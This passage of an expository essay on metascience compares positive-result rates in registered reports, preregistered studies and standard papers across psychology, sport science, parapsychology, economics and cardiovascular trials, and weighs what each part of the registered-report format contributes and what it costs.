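compared with 0.95 if the theory is wrong. After a null result, the chance that the theory is right is 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.95), or about 41%. She has run a well-powered, peer-reviewed study, and her confidence should fall only from 50% to 41%. If each assumption had a 99% chance of holding, it would fall to 13%.

The outcome-neutral checks in a registered report can show that her memory test works, but not whether ten minutes of walking is a fair test of a theory that doesn't specify a duration.

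Sample sizes have a similar weakness. According to Scheel and colleagues, even highly motivated researchers often cannot work out from their theory how large an effect to expect, so they fall back on a convention such as half a standard deviation, known as a medium effect. Our psychologist planned for an effect of that size, a difference of two words when scores have a standard deviation of four. If she chose it by convention, a null result shows that walking probably does not help by as much as two words, but her theory never implied that it would.

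Scheel and colleagues conclude that many psychologists are testing hypotheses too early. They recommend spending more time on the work that makes a test informative: describing a phenomenon, checking measures, running pilot studies, turning verbal theories into mathematical models, and varying conditions to see where an effect stops. One team piloted a standard decision task in rural Bangladesh and found that it confused participants, partly because not everyone read a scale as running from less on the left to more on the right. Without the pilot, the team might have mistaken that confusion for evidence against a theory.

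Scheel and colleagues' longest example is research on *kama muta*, the feeling of being moved or touched. The researchers began with historical texts, interviews, diaries and observation in several cultures, then built a questionnaire and validated it in 19 nations. They first thought the emotion arises when a close relationship suddenly intensifies. But people also felt it when listening alone to some kinds of music, so the team revised the theory to say that a relationship need only become more salient. When Scheel and colleagues wrote their paper, the team still could not reliably produce that change in the laboratory, so it was not ready for a decisive test. Counting positive and negative results would miss nearly all of this progress.

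Exploratory research can be hard to publish. *Cortex* created a format for it called Exploratory Reports, but Scheel and colleagues note that the format attracted few suitable submissions. They suspect that authors and reviewers had too little guidance on what good exploratory research looks like.

Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, shares the low opinion of psychological theory but disagrees about how to improve it. He thinks a theory is just an educated guess, and that a good one is specific enough to be proved wrong. He adds that elaborate methods for building theories may discourage people from making such guesses. He cites a review of the journal *Psychological Science* which found that only 15% of articles from 2009 to 2019 explicitly tested predictions derived from a theory. In his view, psychologists could produce better theories now but have little reason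 to, because a refuted theory has usually meant an unpublishable paper.

He gives an example of what happens when a field rarely has to admit mistakes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 30 clinical psychologists warned of a substantial and sustained rise in mental illness. A task force of *The Lancet*'s COVID-19 Commission later reviewed almost 1,000 studies and concluded that distress did rise in the early months, but that most aspects of it had returned to earlier levels by mid-2020. A critic chose this single forecast after it had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how well psychologists predict in general. But it does show that a field can confirm nearly every hypothesis in its journals and still misjudge a question that matters outside them.

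Haeffel argues that open data, preregistration and larger samples are necessary but not sufficient, because even many replicable findings may still explain nothing. He has more hope for registered reports, since they let researchers publish even when their theories fail. He takes the 44% figure as evidence that psychologists bend results to get published and will readily admit to being wrong once publication is assured. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Many early registered reports were replications, so a negative result usually counted against someone else's theory, and researchers who volunteered for the format may have been unusually willing to be wrong.

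The blog post *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026) argues that researchers in psychology should build the best model they can, collect more data, and improve it, rather than look for strong theories like those in physics and test them. The post says that all models in the social sciences are gross simplifications, so researchers gain little by rejecting a null hypothesis that nobody believed. On this view, the share of hypotheses that the data "support" is close to meaningless, whether or not the studies are registered reports.

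Some critics also argue that preregistration is unnecessary where theory is strong. An astronomer who uses the laws of motion to predict an eclipse gets the same answer before or after the event, so a time stamp adds nothing. They also say, largely correctly, that where theory is weak, a time stamp cannot turn a vague guess into an informative test. But even with a precise theory, researchers still have to decide when to stop collecting data and whom to exclude, and journals still have no reason to print a null result. In-principle acceptance deals with that last problem however good the theory is. And if only 15% of articles in a leading journal test a theory's predictions, the argument about strong theory would apply to few studies in psychology.

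Registered reports may also help theory indirectly, by exposing its gaps. *Nature Human Behaviour* requires 95% power to detect the smallest effect that is meaningful or that earlier research suggests. To meet this requirement, authors have to decide which effects would matter, and they may find no answer in the theory. Scheel and colleagues believe that demands like this have made psychologists notice how many of their hypotheses are unready for testing. But authors still have to do the theoretical work themselves, and they can avoid it if reviewers accept a conventional effect size.

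### Why a low positive rate is not a goal

Readers cannot tell from the 44% positive rate alone how many of the negative results are missed effects. If 46% of hypotheses are true and studies have 90% power, the positive rate is 44% and about 8% of negative results are missed effects. Readers can learn a good deal from the rest. If every hypothesis is true and studies have only 44% power, the positive rate is also 44%, but every negative result is a missed effect.

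Doing worse science is also an easy way to lower the rate of positive results. If 10% of hypotheses are true and power is 35%, only 8% of honestly reported results will be positive. A journal that treated that low rate as a sign of quality would be rewarding careless guesses and small samples. An author could also meet a target for negative results by using an unreliable questionnaire, since random measurement error hides real effects.

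The value of a negative result depends on whether the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter, and on whether the researchers had said beforehand what they would conclude if they found no effect. The right share of positive results depends on the purpose of the research. A laboratory exploring new ideas should expect many of them to fail. But if nine in ten studies checking that a well-established treatment also works in a new hospital were positive, that would not be a sign of bias, because such studies should be expected to succeed.

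## Whether the gap survives closer comparison

The study that found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of standard reports took most of its standard reports from other journals and counted one hypothesis per paper. Later studies matched the papers more closely, and most counted every hypothesis. All of them still found fewer positive results in registered reports, but the gap was 16 to 32 percentage points instead of 52.

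### Matched papers in psychology

O'Mahony collected registered reports published up to October 2020 and compared 170 of them, from psychology and neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and health, with standard reports. She matched each one with two standard reports from the same or an adjacent issue of the same journal, looking first for the closest topic and design, then for a similar population and sample size. She rated 36% of the 340 standard reports "very relevant" to the registered reports they were matched with, 56% "somewhat relevant" and 7% "somewhat irrelevant".

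She and her assistants then recorded every hypothesis they could find. In one article about jokes that disparage minorities, they counted 16: one for the whole article, one for each of its three studies, and four specific predictions within each study. They found no hypothesis in 30 registered reports and 99 standard reports, which left 140 registered and 241 standard reports to compare.

In the average registered report, the data fully or partly supported 46% of the hypotheses, compared with 78% in the average standard report. For full support alone, the figures were 35% and 62%.

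The registered rate is almost the same as the 44% that Scheel and colleagues found. The gap is smaller almost entirely because the standard rate dropped from 96% to 78%. O'Mahony changed two things that could have lowered the standard rate.

The measured gap depends partly on how many hypotheses coders count in each paper. If a standard report supports its first two hypotheses but not its third, it scores 100% when coders count only the first and 67% when they count all three. Researchers can put a successful hypothesis first in a standard report, so counting only first hypotheses inflates the success rate of those reports.

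The other difference is the matching, which matters because journals that offer registered reports may print more null results in every format. Matching makes the comparison fairer but limits the question to the format's effect within such journals. And if offering registered reports made editors friendlier to null results in all formats, matching would hide part of that effect. Because O'Mahony changed the count and the matching together, it is unclear from her averages how much each contributed. She intended to make her database public, and a recount of first hypotheses alone would help separate their effects.

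Even after matching, about 28% of the registered reports included a direct replication of another team's work, compared with 3% of the standard reports. Allen and Mehler found support for only 34% of the hypotheses in registered replications. If that rate applied here, and if all 48 registered reports with direct replications were among the 140 that had hypotheses, the support rate in the other registered reports would be about 52%. The gap with the standard reports, at 78%, would then fall from 32 percentage points to about 26.

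Coding errors are harder to rule out. O'Mahony did not preregister the study, and two people independently coded only about 30 of the papers. She usually checked the rest herself. But coders could clearly identify 69% of the hypotheses in the average registered report and 68% in the average standard one, so the gap is probably not due to failed predictions being easier to spot in registered reports.

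She also looked for HARKing directly, in 12 registered reports and 12 standard reports with preregistered plans. She compared each plan with the finished paper and counted any hypothesis added, removed or changed in meaning. She found no HARKing in the registered reports and some in the standard ones. The sample is tiny, but the result shows one way that standard reports could gain positive results without better research.

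### A small test in sport science

Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*. Their study was also a registered report, so reviewers had approved the method before the team knew the results. They screened 4,693 database records and found only ten registered reports with at least one hypothesis, which they compared with 59 standard reports from the same journals and years.

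The data supported the first hypothesis in 70% of the registered reports and 86% of the standard ones (p = .095). The 70% is seven of ten papers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. The p-value matches a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about .19, so the results for first hypotheses alone are weak evidence of a gap.

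When Tsai and colleagues counted every hypothesis, 54% of the 41 in registered reports were supported, compared with 79% of the 162 in standard reports (p < .001). This is stronger evidence of a gap, though not as strong as it looks, because the 41 hypotheses came from ten papers and hypotheses in the same paper tend to succeed or fail together.

Counting every hypothesis instead of only the first widened the gap here from 16 points to 25. It should have narrowed if standard reports list their supported hypotheses first and registered reports do not. With so few papers, the widening may be due to chance. The gap was already small on first hypotheses, which suggests that the matching, or something about sport science, matters more than how many hypotheses are counted. The 86% rate of positive findings in standard reports was significantly below the rate in psychology, but Tsai and colleagues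 warn that the two samples differ in period, selection and matching.

Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite two more comparisons in psychology, in which the preregistered papers included registered reports. In one, which looked at first hypotheses, 64% of results were positive in preregistered papers and 79% in standard papers. The other counted all formal analyses and took its standard papers from the same journal issues as the preregistered ones. There, 48% of results were positive in preregistered papers and 66% in standard papers.

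### Parapsychology, where there may be nothing to find

In psychology and sport science, riskier hypotheses could still explain part of the gap, because nobody knows which hypotheses are true. Parapsychology comes close to removing that problem. Parapsychologists test for abilities such as extrasensory perception (gaining information without the senses) and psychokinesis (influencing objects by thought). If no such ability exists, every hypothesis that depends on one is false, and the formula for the expected share of positive results becomes

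0 × power + 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

If none of the tested effects exist, about 5% of sound, honestly reported tests should be positive in either format, regardless of how bold the hypotheses are or how large the samples. A rate well above that has to come from bias, faulty experiments or fraud.

Recent evidence supports the premise, though many parapsychologists would reject it. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025) reports three attempts to repeat Bem's first experiment. In one, participants chose correctly in 50.07% of 217,800 trials with erotic pictures, compared with the 53.1% Bem had reported. In another, the planned test found no effect, but an exploratory analysis found an anomaly in the opposite direction to Bem's.

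The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of the registered report from 1976 until the early 1990s. Its founding editors, Martin Johnson and Sybo Schouten of the University of Utrecht, urged authors to submit their hypotheses, sample sizes and planned statistics before collecting data, and gave priority to those who did. The journal also printed ordinary papers, so researchers can compare the two formats within the same journal and period.

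Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports: an early example and analysis*, compared 25 registered reports from the *European Journal of Parapsychology* with 35 other papers from the journal. An assistant removed the front pages, which showed whether a paper was a registered report, and shuffled the papers so that the two coders worked blind. Neither O'Mahony nor Scheel's team used blind coding. In the registered reports, 11 of 131 tests were significant (8.4%), compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the other papers. Wiseman's team found no sign that the difference came from the type of ability tested or from a change over the years.

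This early format was looser than the modern one. Reviewers saw the plan but not the finished paper. As far as Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot know, nobody kept the plans, so it is impossible to check whether the authors followed them.

The second comparison uses a study registry that the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run since 2012. The registry cannot guarantee publication, so its entries are preregistrations rather than registered reports. But its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for changes to nearly all of them. They post the final version publicly, and authors cannot alter or withdraw it once testing has begun.

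Wiseman and Watt found results for 38 confirmatory studies in the registry. The data supported 16 of the 100 hypotheses in these studies, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in papers without preregistration from the same nine journals and years. Because some experiments tested several related hypotheses, Wiseman and Watt also counted the experiments with at least one supported hypothesis. These made up 33% of the registered experiments and 63% of those without preregistration.

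Watt helped to found the registry, and the coders worked from the registration documents, so they knew which group each study belonged to. The registry group also includes results that no journal has published, whereas the comparison group contains only published papers. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what authors and journals leave out, as well as how authors analysed the published studies.

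Sixteen percent is still three times the rate expected by chance. If the 100 tests were independent and every hypothesis was false, the probability of 16 or more positive results would be about 1 in 27,000. Related hypotheses do not explain the excess either. With an average of 2.4 hypotheses per experiment, about five of the 42 experiments should have had at least one positive result by chance, but 14 did.

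Missing results could account for some of the excess, since 15 of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry had no posted results. If each of those studies tested as many hypotheses as the others did, and all of those hypotheses failed, the rate would drop to about 11.5%, still more than double the expected figure.

Some authors may also have departed from their plans. Wiseman and Watt did not check for this, but they note that about a third of registered clinical trials publish a different main outcome from the one they registered. The experiments may also have been faulty. If a participant can pick up a cue from the experimenter, or a supposedly random sequence has a pattern, the planned analysis will give a positive result that has nothing to do with psychic powers. A reviewer can catch some of these faults from the plan, but not a badly shielded room. Fraud is possible as well, and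 a believer can add that the effect may be real. I put most weight on faulty experiments and departures from plans, because parapsychology has a long history of disputes over such faults, but the data do not settle the question.

The ordinary papers matter more for psychology. Journals published support for nearly half the hypotheses in a field where every hypothesis may be false. Careful researchers may have been more likely to register their studies, so registration may not have caused the whole gap. But if the hypotheses are all false, sound and honestly reported experiments would have given positive results about 5% of the time, whoever ran them. Rates of 28.4% and 46.6% therefore still point to a great deal of bias or error.

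### The comparisons on one scale

Gaps in percentage points are hard to compare when one field starts from 96% and another from 28%. It is easier to compare odds, the number of positive results divided by the number of negative ones. If positive results are four times as likely as negative ones to be published, the published odds are four times the true odds, whatever the starting rate.

| Comparison | Registered | Standard | Gap in points | Ratio of the odds |
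|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology, first hypothesis | 44% | 96% | 52 | 31 |
| O’Mahony, psychology, all hypotheses | 46% | 78% | 32 | 4.2 |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science, first hypothesis | 70% | 86% | 16 | 2.7 |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science, all hypotheses | 54% | 79% | 25 | 3.3 |
| Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, parapsychology journal | 8.4% | 28.4% | 20 | 4.3 |
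| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology registry | 16% | 46.6% | 31 | 4.6 |

The closer comparisons all give a ratio between about 3 and 5, even though their positive rates range from 8% to 86%. Some of that agreement is luck, since the 95% intervals for the two parapsychology ratios both start at about 2 and end between 8 and 9. The interval for the original comparison, about 12 to 80, is entirely above the ratios from the closer comparisons.

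This lowers the estimate of how strongly the literature favours positive results. On the earlier assumption that standard reports have 50% power, positive results had to be about 70 times as likely to be published as negative ones. With O'Mahony's figures in place of 44% and 96%, the same calculation gives about 10 times.

Both numbers could be roughly right, because they may measure different things. A paper whose main prediction fails may never be published, while a paper whose third prediction fails can be published quite easily if the first two worked. Counting only first hypotheses would then show the strong selection for positive main results, and counting all hypotheses would make that selection look weaker. The first hypotheses in sport science do not fit this explanation, but ten registered reports are too few to test it.

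### Whether the null results come from poor studies

Registered reports could also have more null results because the studies are worse. An author who is guaranteed publication has less reason to run the experiment carefully.

One of O'Mahony's findings seems to support this. Some experiments include a manipulation check, which tests whether a treatment had its intended effect, such as whether a sad film made people sad. Among papers that reported such checks, the average pass rate was 77% for registered reports and 95% for standard reports. The registered experiments may have been worse, but it is equally possible that researchers leave failed checks out of standard reports or never publish the studies in which they occur.

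Failed checks could explain only part of the gap. About a third of the registered reports included a check. If every check that was not clearly passed had prevented a positive result, that would account for about 8 points of the 32-point gap. Similar failures may have gone undetected in papers without checks, in both formats.

Soderberg, Errington and colleagues tested the quality of registered reports more directly by asking 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 standard reports on 19 criteria (summarised in Center for Open Science, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, 2021). Half of the standard reports had the same lead authors as the registered ones, and the other half were on similar topics and came from the same journals at around the same time.

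Each rater read one paper of each kind, in random order and in sections. They judged the introduction and methods of each paper's last study before reading its results. Otherwise, a rater who knew that a study had found nothing might look for faults in its method.

Registered reports averaged higher on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for methodological rigour, analytical rigour and overall quality. They were slight for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research, and standard reports may have been as good or a little better on those two.

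These ratings make it unlikely that poor design explains the extra null results. They are weaker evidence about execution, since a rater cannot tell from a methods section whether a research assistant rushed the instructions. The sample of registered reports was also small, and the Center for Open Science, which led the study, promotes the format.

The standard reports by the same lead authors help answer another objection, that registered reports simply attract careful people. According to O'Mahony, Soderberg's team found a plan for choosing the sample size in 17% of the standard reports matched by journal, 29% of those matched by author, and 90% of the registered reports. Authors who use the format seem somewhat more careful than their colleagues even in standard reports, but most of the difference appears only when they write a registered report.

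In O'Mahony's data, registered reports planned for and recruited more participants than standard reports, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once researchers had excluded unusable data. Their advantage in statistical power may therefore be smaller than their planned sample sizes suggest.

### The randomized trial

In every comparison so far, authors chose the format. In a randomized trial, researchers planning a study would agree to write it up in either format, and a computer would assign them a registered report or a standard one. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would have the same mix of bold and safe hypotheses and of careful and careless authors, so a difference in positive results would be an effect of the format.

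The trial would have to follow every study, including unpublished ones. A comparison of only published papers could show that the formats differ but not why. If the trial also included unpublished results, researchers could see how many negative results disappear before publication and how many turn positive during the analysis.

If the true rates of positive findings were 46% and 78%, a comparison with about 45 finished studies in each group would have 90% power to detect the difference. Detecting a gap of 15 percentage points with the same power would take about 230 in each group.

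Medicine allows a rough comparison because registration became compulsory there, so researchers could no longer leave their safer hypotheses unregistered. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot describe a study of large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease. Before registration became compulsory in 2000, 57% of the trials reported a significant effect, and afterwards 8% did. However, treatments and methods may have changed over the same years.

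*NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek et al., 2022) proposed a randomized trial of registered reports, which the US National Science Foundation funded. HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* lists a $750,000 grant to the Center for Open Science, running from September 2022 to August 2026, for a trial in collaboration with journals.

The Center for Open Science has used the grant for two trials, and neither compares registered reports with standard ones. *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes the first, which recruits researchers who want early access to the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of well-being in 22 countries. The Center assigns them either to preregister their analysis or to submit it to a journal as a registered report. The trial could show what journal review adds to preregistration, but it has no group that works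 without a plan.

The trial's design also limits what it can show about bias. Researchers in the registered-report group may get the data before a journal has accepted their plan, and they may abandon the format if it goes badly. The Center describes the trial as mainly about experiences and timelines. Early access is also a weaker reason to join now that anyone can use the first two rounds of data, as Baylor University's *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study* announced. In October 2026 the trial was still enrolling researchers and had posted no results.

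The second trial tests a smaller change. Haber, Errington and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review*, explain that large experiments on journal policy are hard to run because of logistics, ethics, the number of papers required and a general attachment to existing practice. They propose "Registered Revisions", which apply only when reviewers of an ordinary paper ask for new data or analyses. The paper's authors write a plan for the extra work, and if the editor approves it, the journal promises to publish the paper regardless of the new results.

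According to the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, seven journals in a pilot had randomized 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, and five of those manuscripts had reached a final decision. The Center is now recruiting more journals. The trial mainly measures the time to a decision, but it will also record how often authors report null results. Even a large effect would not settle the main question, because these authors already have their first results when they submit, and any bias in choosing or analysing those results has already occurred.

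## Which part of the format does the work, and what it costs

A registered report combines a plan fixed in advance, expert review of that plan, and a journal's promise to publish. Researchers can also use these parts separately. Preregistration, which only fixes the plan, gives one researcher some extra work, while a registered report also takes up editors' and reviewers' time and delays the study. If fixing the plan alone removed most of the bias, psychologists could get most of the benefit without the delay.

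### What each ingredient can stop

A fixed plan works against p-hacking and HARKing, as long as it is specific, the researcher follows it, and someone compares it with the finished paper. It doesn't make journals publish null results, although it may leave a public record that the study took place. It also doesn't fix a weak design, such as testing 20 people per group with an unreliable questionnaire.

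Expert reviewers can improve weak designs and loose plans by asking for a bigger sample or a stricter rule on whom to exclude. That may be one reason the raters recruited by Soderberg's team gave registered reports higher marks for rigour. But reviewing the plan cannot stop an author from departing from it later, or a journal from rejecting the paper because of its results.

Guaranteed publication stops journals from choosing papers by their results and removes one of the main reasons to p-hack. But an author with a favourite theory or a product to sell may still want a positive result, and without a fixed plan she can go looking for one. She can also withdraw a disappointing paper.

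Some arithmetic shows how much a plan could achieve by itself. In the earlier example of moderate p-hacking, researchers got positive results 53% of the time, compared with 26% if they ran only the planned test. Suppose a positive result is ten times as likely to be published as a negative one, which is roughly what O'Mahony's comparison implied. For a share *p* of positive results before selection,

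published share of positive results = 10*p* ÷ (10*p* + 1 − *p*).

In this calculation, 92% of published results are positive with p-hacking. If every researcher followed a perfect plan and so avoided p-hacking, 78% would still be positive. Readers would see the true rate of 26% only if publication also stopped depending on the result.

### Preregistration without a journal's promise

Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared 93 preregistered studies, all they could find by the end of 2018, with 900 studies that were not preregistered, drawn at random from 90 psychology journals. From each article they took the first effect that addressed its main question. That effect was significant in 64% of the preregistered studies and 79% of the others. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.16 in the preregistered studies and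 0.36 in the others.

Only 16 of the 93 preregistered studies were described in their papers as registered reports, so most of the difference must come from studies with no known promise of publication. The average effect was 0.18 in the registered reports and 0.22 in the other preregistered studies, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

It is harder to say that preregistration caused the difference, because the two sets of studies also differed in other ways. Of the preregistered studies, 55% were replications. Only 1% of the preregistered studies looked at clinical groups, compared with 23% of the ordinary studies, which went back as far as 1912. The difference in effect size also depended heavily on design. In studies that compared separate groups of people, the median effect was 0.12 with preregistration and 0.34 without. In studies that tested the same people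 under different conditions, the medians were 0.31 and 0.38. Schäfer and Schwarz suggest that the second design usually has more statistical power, which leaves less room for bias.

Larger samples may also explain part of the fall in effect size from 0.36 to 0.16. The median preregistered study had 268 participants, compared with 89 in the median ordinary study. A correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant with 89 people, but only about 0.12 with 268, so selection for significance exaggerates effects less in larger samples. This could lower the reported effects even if researchers analysed their data no more honestly than before.

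Pick, Takola and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that the studies showing a benefit from preregistration grouped registered reports with other preregistered studies. They know of only one study that left registered reports out, a 2024 comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, and it found almost no difference. In that comparison, 69% of results were positive in preregistered psychology studies and 68% in other studies. (Pick and colleagues' summary mislabels these percentages as the shares of null results.) The average effect sizes were 0.29 and 0.36, a difference that was not statistically significant.

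Van den Akker's team matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered studies from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The odds of a positive result were practically equal in the two groups, and the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the odds ratio was about 1.75. In the closer comparisons of registered reports with standard reports, the odds were about three to five times as high in the standard reports. If the counts are comparable, the matched study is strong evidence against a gap that large between preregistered and non-preregistered studies.

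The coders counted results differently for preregistered studies and ordinary ones. For preregistered studies, they looked for the result that matched each planned hypothesis. For the others, they expected the main hypothesis to be too hard to find, so they counted every result in the results section except checks and exploratory tests. Minor results are probably significant less often than the ones a paper is built on, so this method could have lowered the rate for ordinary studies and hidden a real difference between the two groups. Consistent with this, the 68% rate is lower than the 79% that Schäfer and Schwarz found by taking one key result per paper.

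The preregistered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116. If 116 people gave 50% power, 216 would give about 76%, so honest researchers would get more positive results. That could offset some of the drop from reduced p-hacking. But van den Akker's team still found no difference in positive results after adjusting for sample size, so this effect is probably small.

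Preregistered studies tended to be better planned. In 55% of them, the researchers had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the other studies. But this may be because careful researchers are more likely to preregister, just as they may be more likely to choose registered reports.

### Plans that nobody checks

A plan only restrains researchers who follow it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the articles that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors got the badge by declaring that they had a public plan, and nobody reviewed the plans.

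The articles came with 38 plans, 11 of which were unusable for the comparison. In four cases it was unclear which document was the final plan, and seven plans lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose. Such departures were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), both of which leave room for p-hacking.

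Many departures were harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and reported the error. Some authors removed duplicate internet addresses without mentioning it in the plan, because they considered it standard practice. Claesen and colleagues stress that a departure does not prove p-hacking, and that sticking to a flawed plan would be bad science. But a reader who sees the badge and does not open the plan will assume that the authors followed it.

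Preregistration was new to psychology at the time, and the sample was small, but Claesen and colleagues cite similar results from elsewhere. In a sample of 93 economics and political science papers, more than a third departed from their planned hypotheses. In a sample of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020, 65% had undisclosed departures, although plans became more specific and authors kept to them better over those years.

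One common reason for departures from the plan was that reviewers had asked for changes after the data were collected. Registered reports largely avoid this, and their second review should catch undisclosed departures. But readers can't always check this themselves. In 2018, only half of the journals that had permanently adopted registered reports required authors to make the approved plans public, though most now do.

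Economics offers a way to separate registering a study from planning its analysis, because the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials requires some basic details but makes an analysis plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Of these articles, 83 reported preregistered studies, and 44 of the 83 also had an analysis plan.

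In one test, Brodeur and colleagues compared results just either side of the significance threshold. If researchers and journals ignore the threshold, results that barely reach it should be about as common as results that barely miss it. A surplus on the significant side suggests p-hacking or selection of significant results. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced the surplus. Articles with an analysis plan had less of it, at least around the 5% threshold, and so did preregistered trials that discussed statistical power or sample size.

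Nobody reviews the plans in that registry, so a detailed plan may help even without expert review. But the economists who wrote detailed plans may also have been more careful. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, because authors could write them just to meet the requirement.

### The fall in positive heart trials

The drop in positive heart trials from 57% to 8%, mentioned earlier, is the most dramatic before-and-after comparison. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. Investigators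 had registered all of the later trials publicly on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

The heart trials help separate the effects of different parts of the format because trials this expensive are nearly always published, whatever they find, which leaves little room for publication bias. If registration caused the drop, it must have done so mainly by stopping investigators from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results.

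There is some direct evidence that it did. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If their investigators had been free to call that measure the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as positive, almost the same as the old rate. The exact number depends on whether the two successful trials are among the twelve.

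But Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The funding agency also became more involved. Investigators had designed most of the earlier trials themselves, while the agency took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials faced tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

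The main outcomes also changed, but this doesn't explain the drop. In 16 of the 30 earlier trials, the main outcome was something short of illness or death, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which treatments can often change more easily. Only about four of the later trials used such measures. Even among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share showing a benefit fell from about 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

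Timing is a more serious problem. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened, so their investigators cannot have registered them at the outset. They may have fixed their main outcomes in internal documents, or registered before anyone had seen the results. Either way, comparing the two percentages is a weaker test of planning in advance than it appears.

Studies of ordinary medical trials have not found the same pattern. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings*, found little difference in positive results between registered and unregistered trials, even after accounting for the timing of registration. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* reports that 53% of registered and 56% of unregistered acupuncture trials had a significant main result.

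Many registrations also come too late to restrain anyone. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports that a fifth of the registered trials in a sample from gastroenterology and liver journals were registered only retrospectively. But late registration cannot be the whole explanation, because the acupuncture trials registered on time had a slightly higher rate of significant results (58%) than the rest (51%).

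### Comparing the combinations

The table puts the main comparisons on the scale used for registered reports. The last column shows how many times higher the odds of a positive result were without the plan.

| Comparison | Who reviewed the plan | Was publication assured? | Positive with plan | Positive without | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | Usually nobody | No | 69% | 68% | 1.0 |
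| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | Journals, for 16 of 93 studies | For those 16 | 64% | 79% | 2.1 |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology registry | Registry staff | No | 16% | 46.6% | 4.6 |
| O'Mahony, registered reports in psychology | Journal reviewers | Yes | 46% | 78% | 4.2 |
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | The funder, in most later trials | Nearly, in practice | 8% | 57% | 15 |

The gap is widest where someone other than the authors helped with the plan. This could be a coincidence, since the rows cover different fields and ways of counting results, and the parapsychology registry includes unpublished results. But together with the evidence from economics, the pattern suggests that a time stamp does little unless the plan is specific and researchers follow it, and review is one way to ensure both.

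None of these comparisons isolates the effect of guaranteed publication. To measure it, researchers would need two groups of studies with equally detailed and well-checked plans, only one of which had a journal's promise to publish. The Center for Open Science's trial with the Global Flourishing Study comes closest, but its registered-report group gets journal review along with the promise. For now, the case for guaranteed publication is based more on reasoning than on data.

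### What authors give up

The most obvious drawback is the wait. Stage 1 review takes nine weeks on average, a long time for someone on a one-year contract or with a grant that requires data collection to start at once. Clinical researchers can wait longer, because a journal and an ethics committee may both insist on approving the exact protocol. If either asks for a change, the protocol goes back to the other. Researchers who write standard reports can also lose months when one journal after another rejects a finished paper, but by then they have their data.

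Larger samples cost more money. A researcher who wants 90% power needs about 77 people to detect a correlation of 0.36, the median that Schäfer and Schwarz found in ordinary studies, but about 406 to detect 0.16, the median in preregistered studies. The larger sample may be affordable for an online survey, but it may rule out a study that needs brain scans or patients with a rare disease, unless several laboratories work together.

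This drawback has not kept junior researchers away. At *Cortex*, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers led 78% of the registered reports submitted, compared with 67% of regular articles. They may value a guaranteed publication more than senior colleagues do, because an unpublished study hurts them more.

The format also makes it slower to change plans. In some laboratories, the result of one experiment determines the design of the next within days. If every step needed a new round of review, a month's work could take a year. Researchers can register rules for decisions they foresee, or do the early steps as pilot work and submit only the final test. Neither helps much when they don't yet know what they are looking for, so a registered report is the wrong format for such work.

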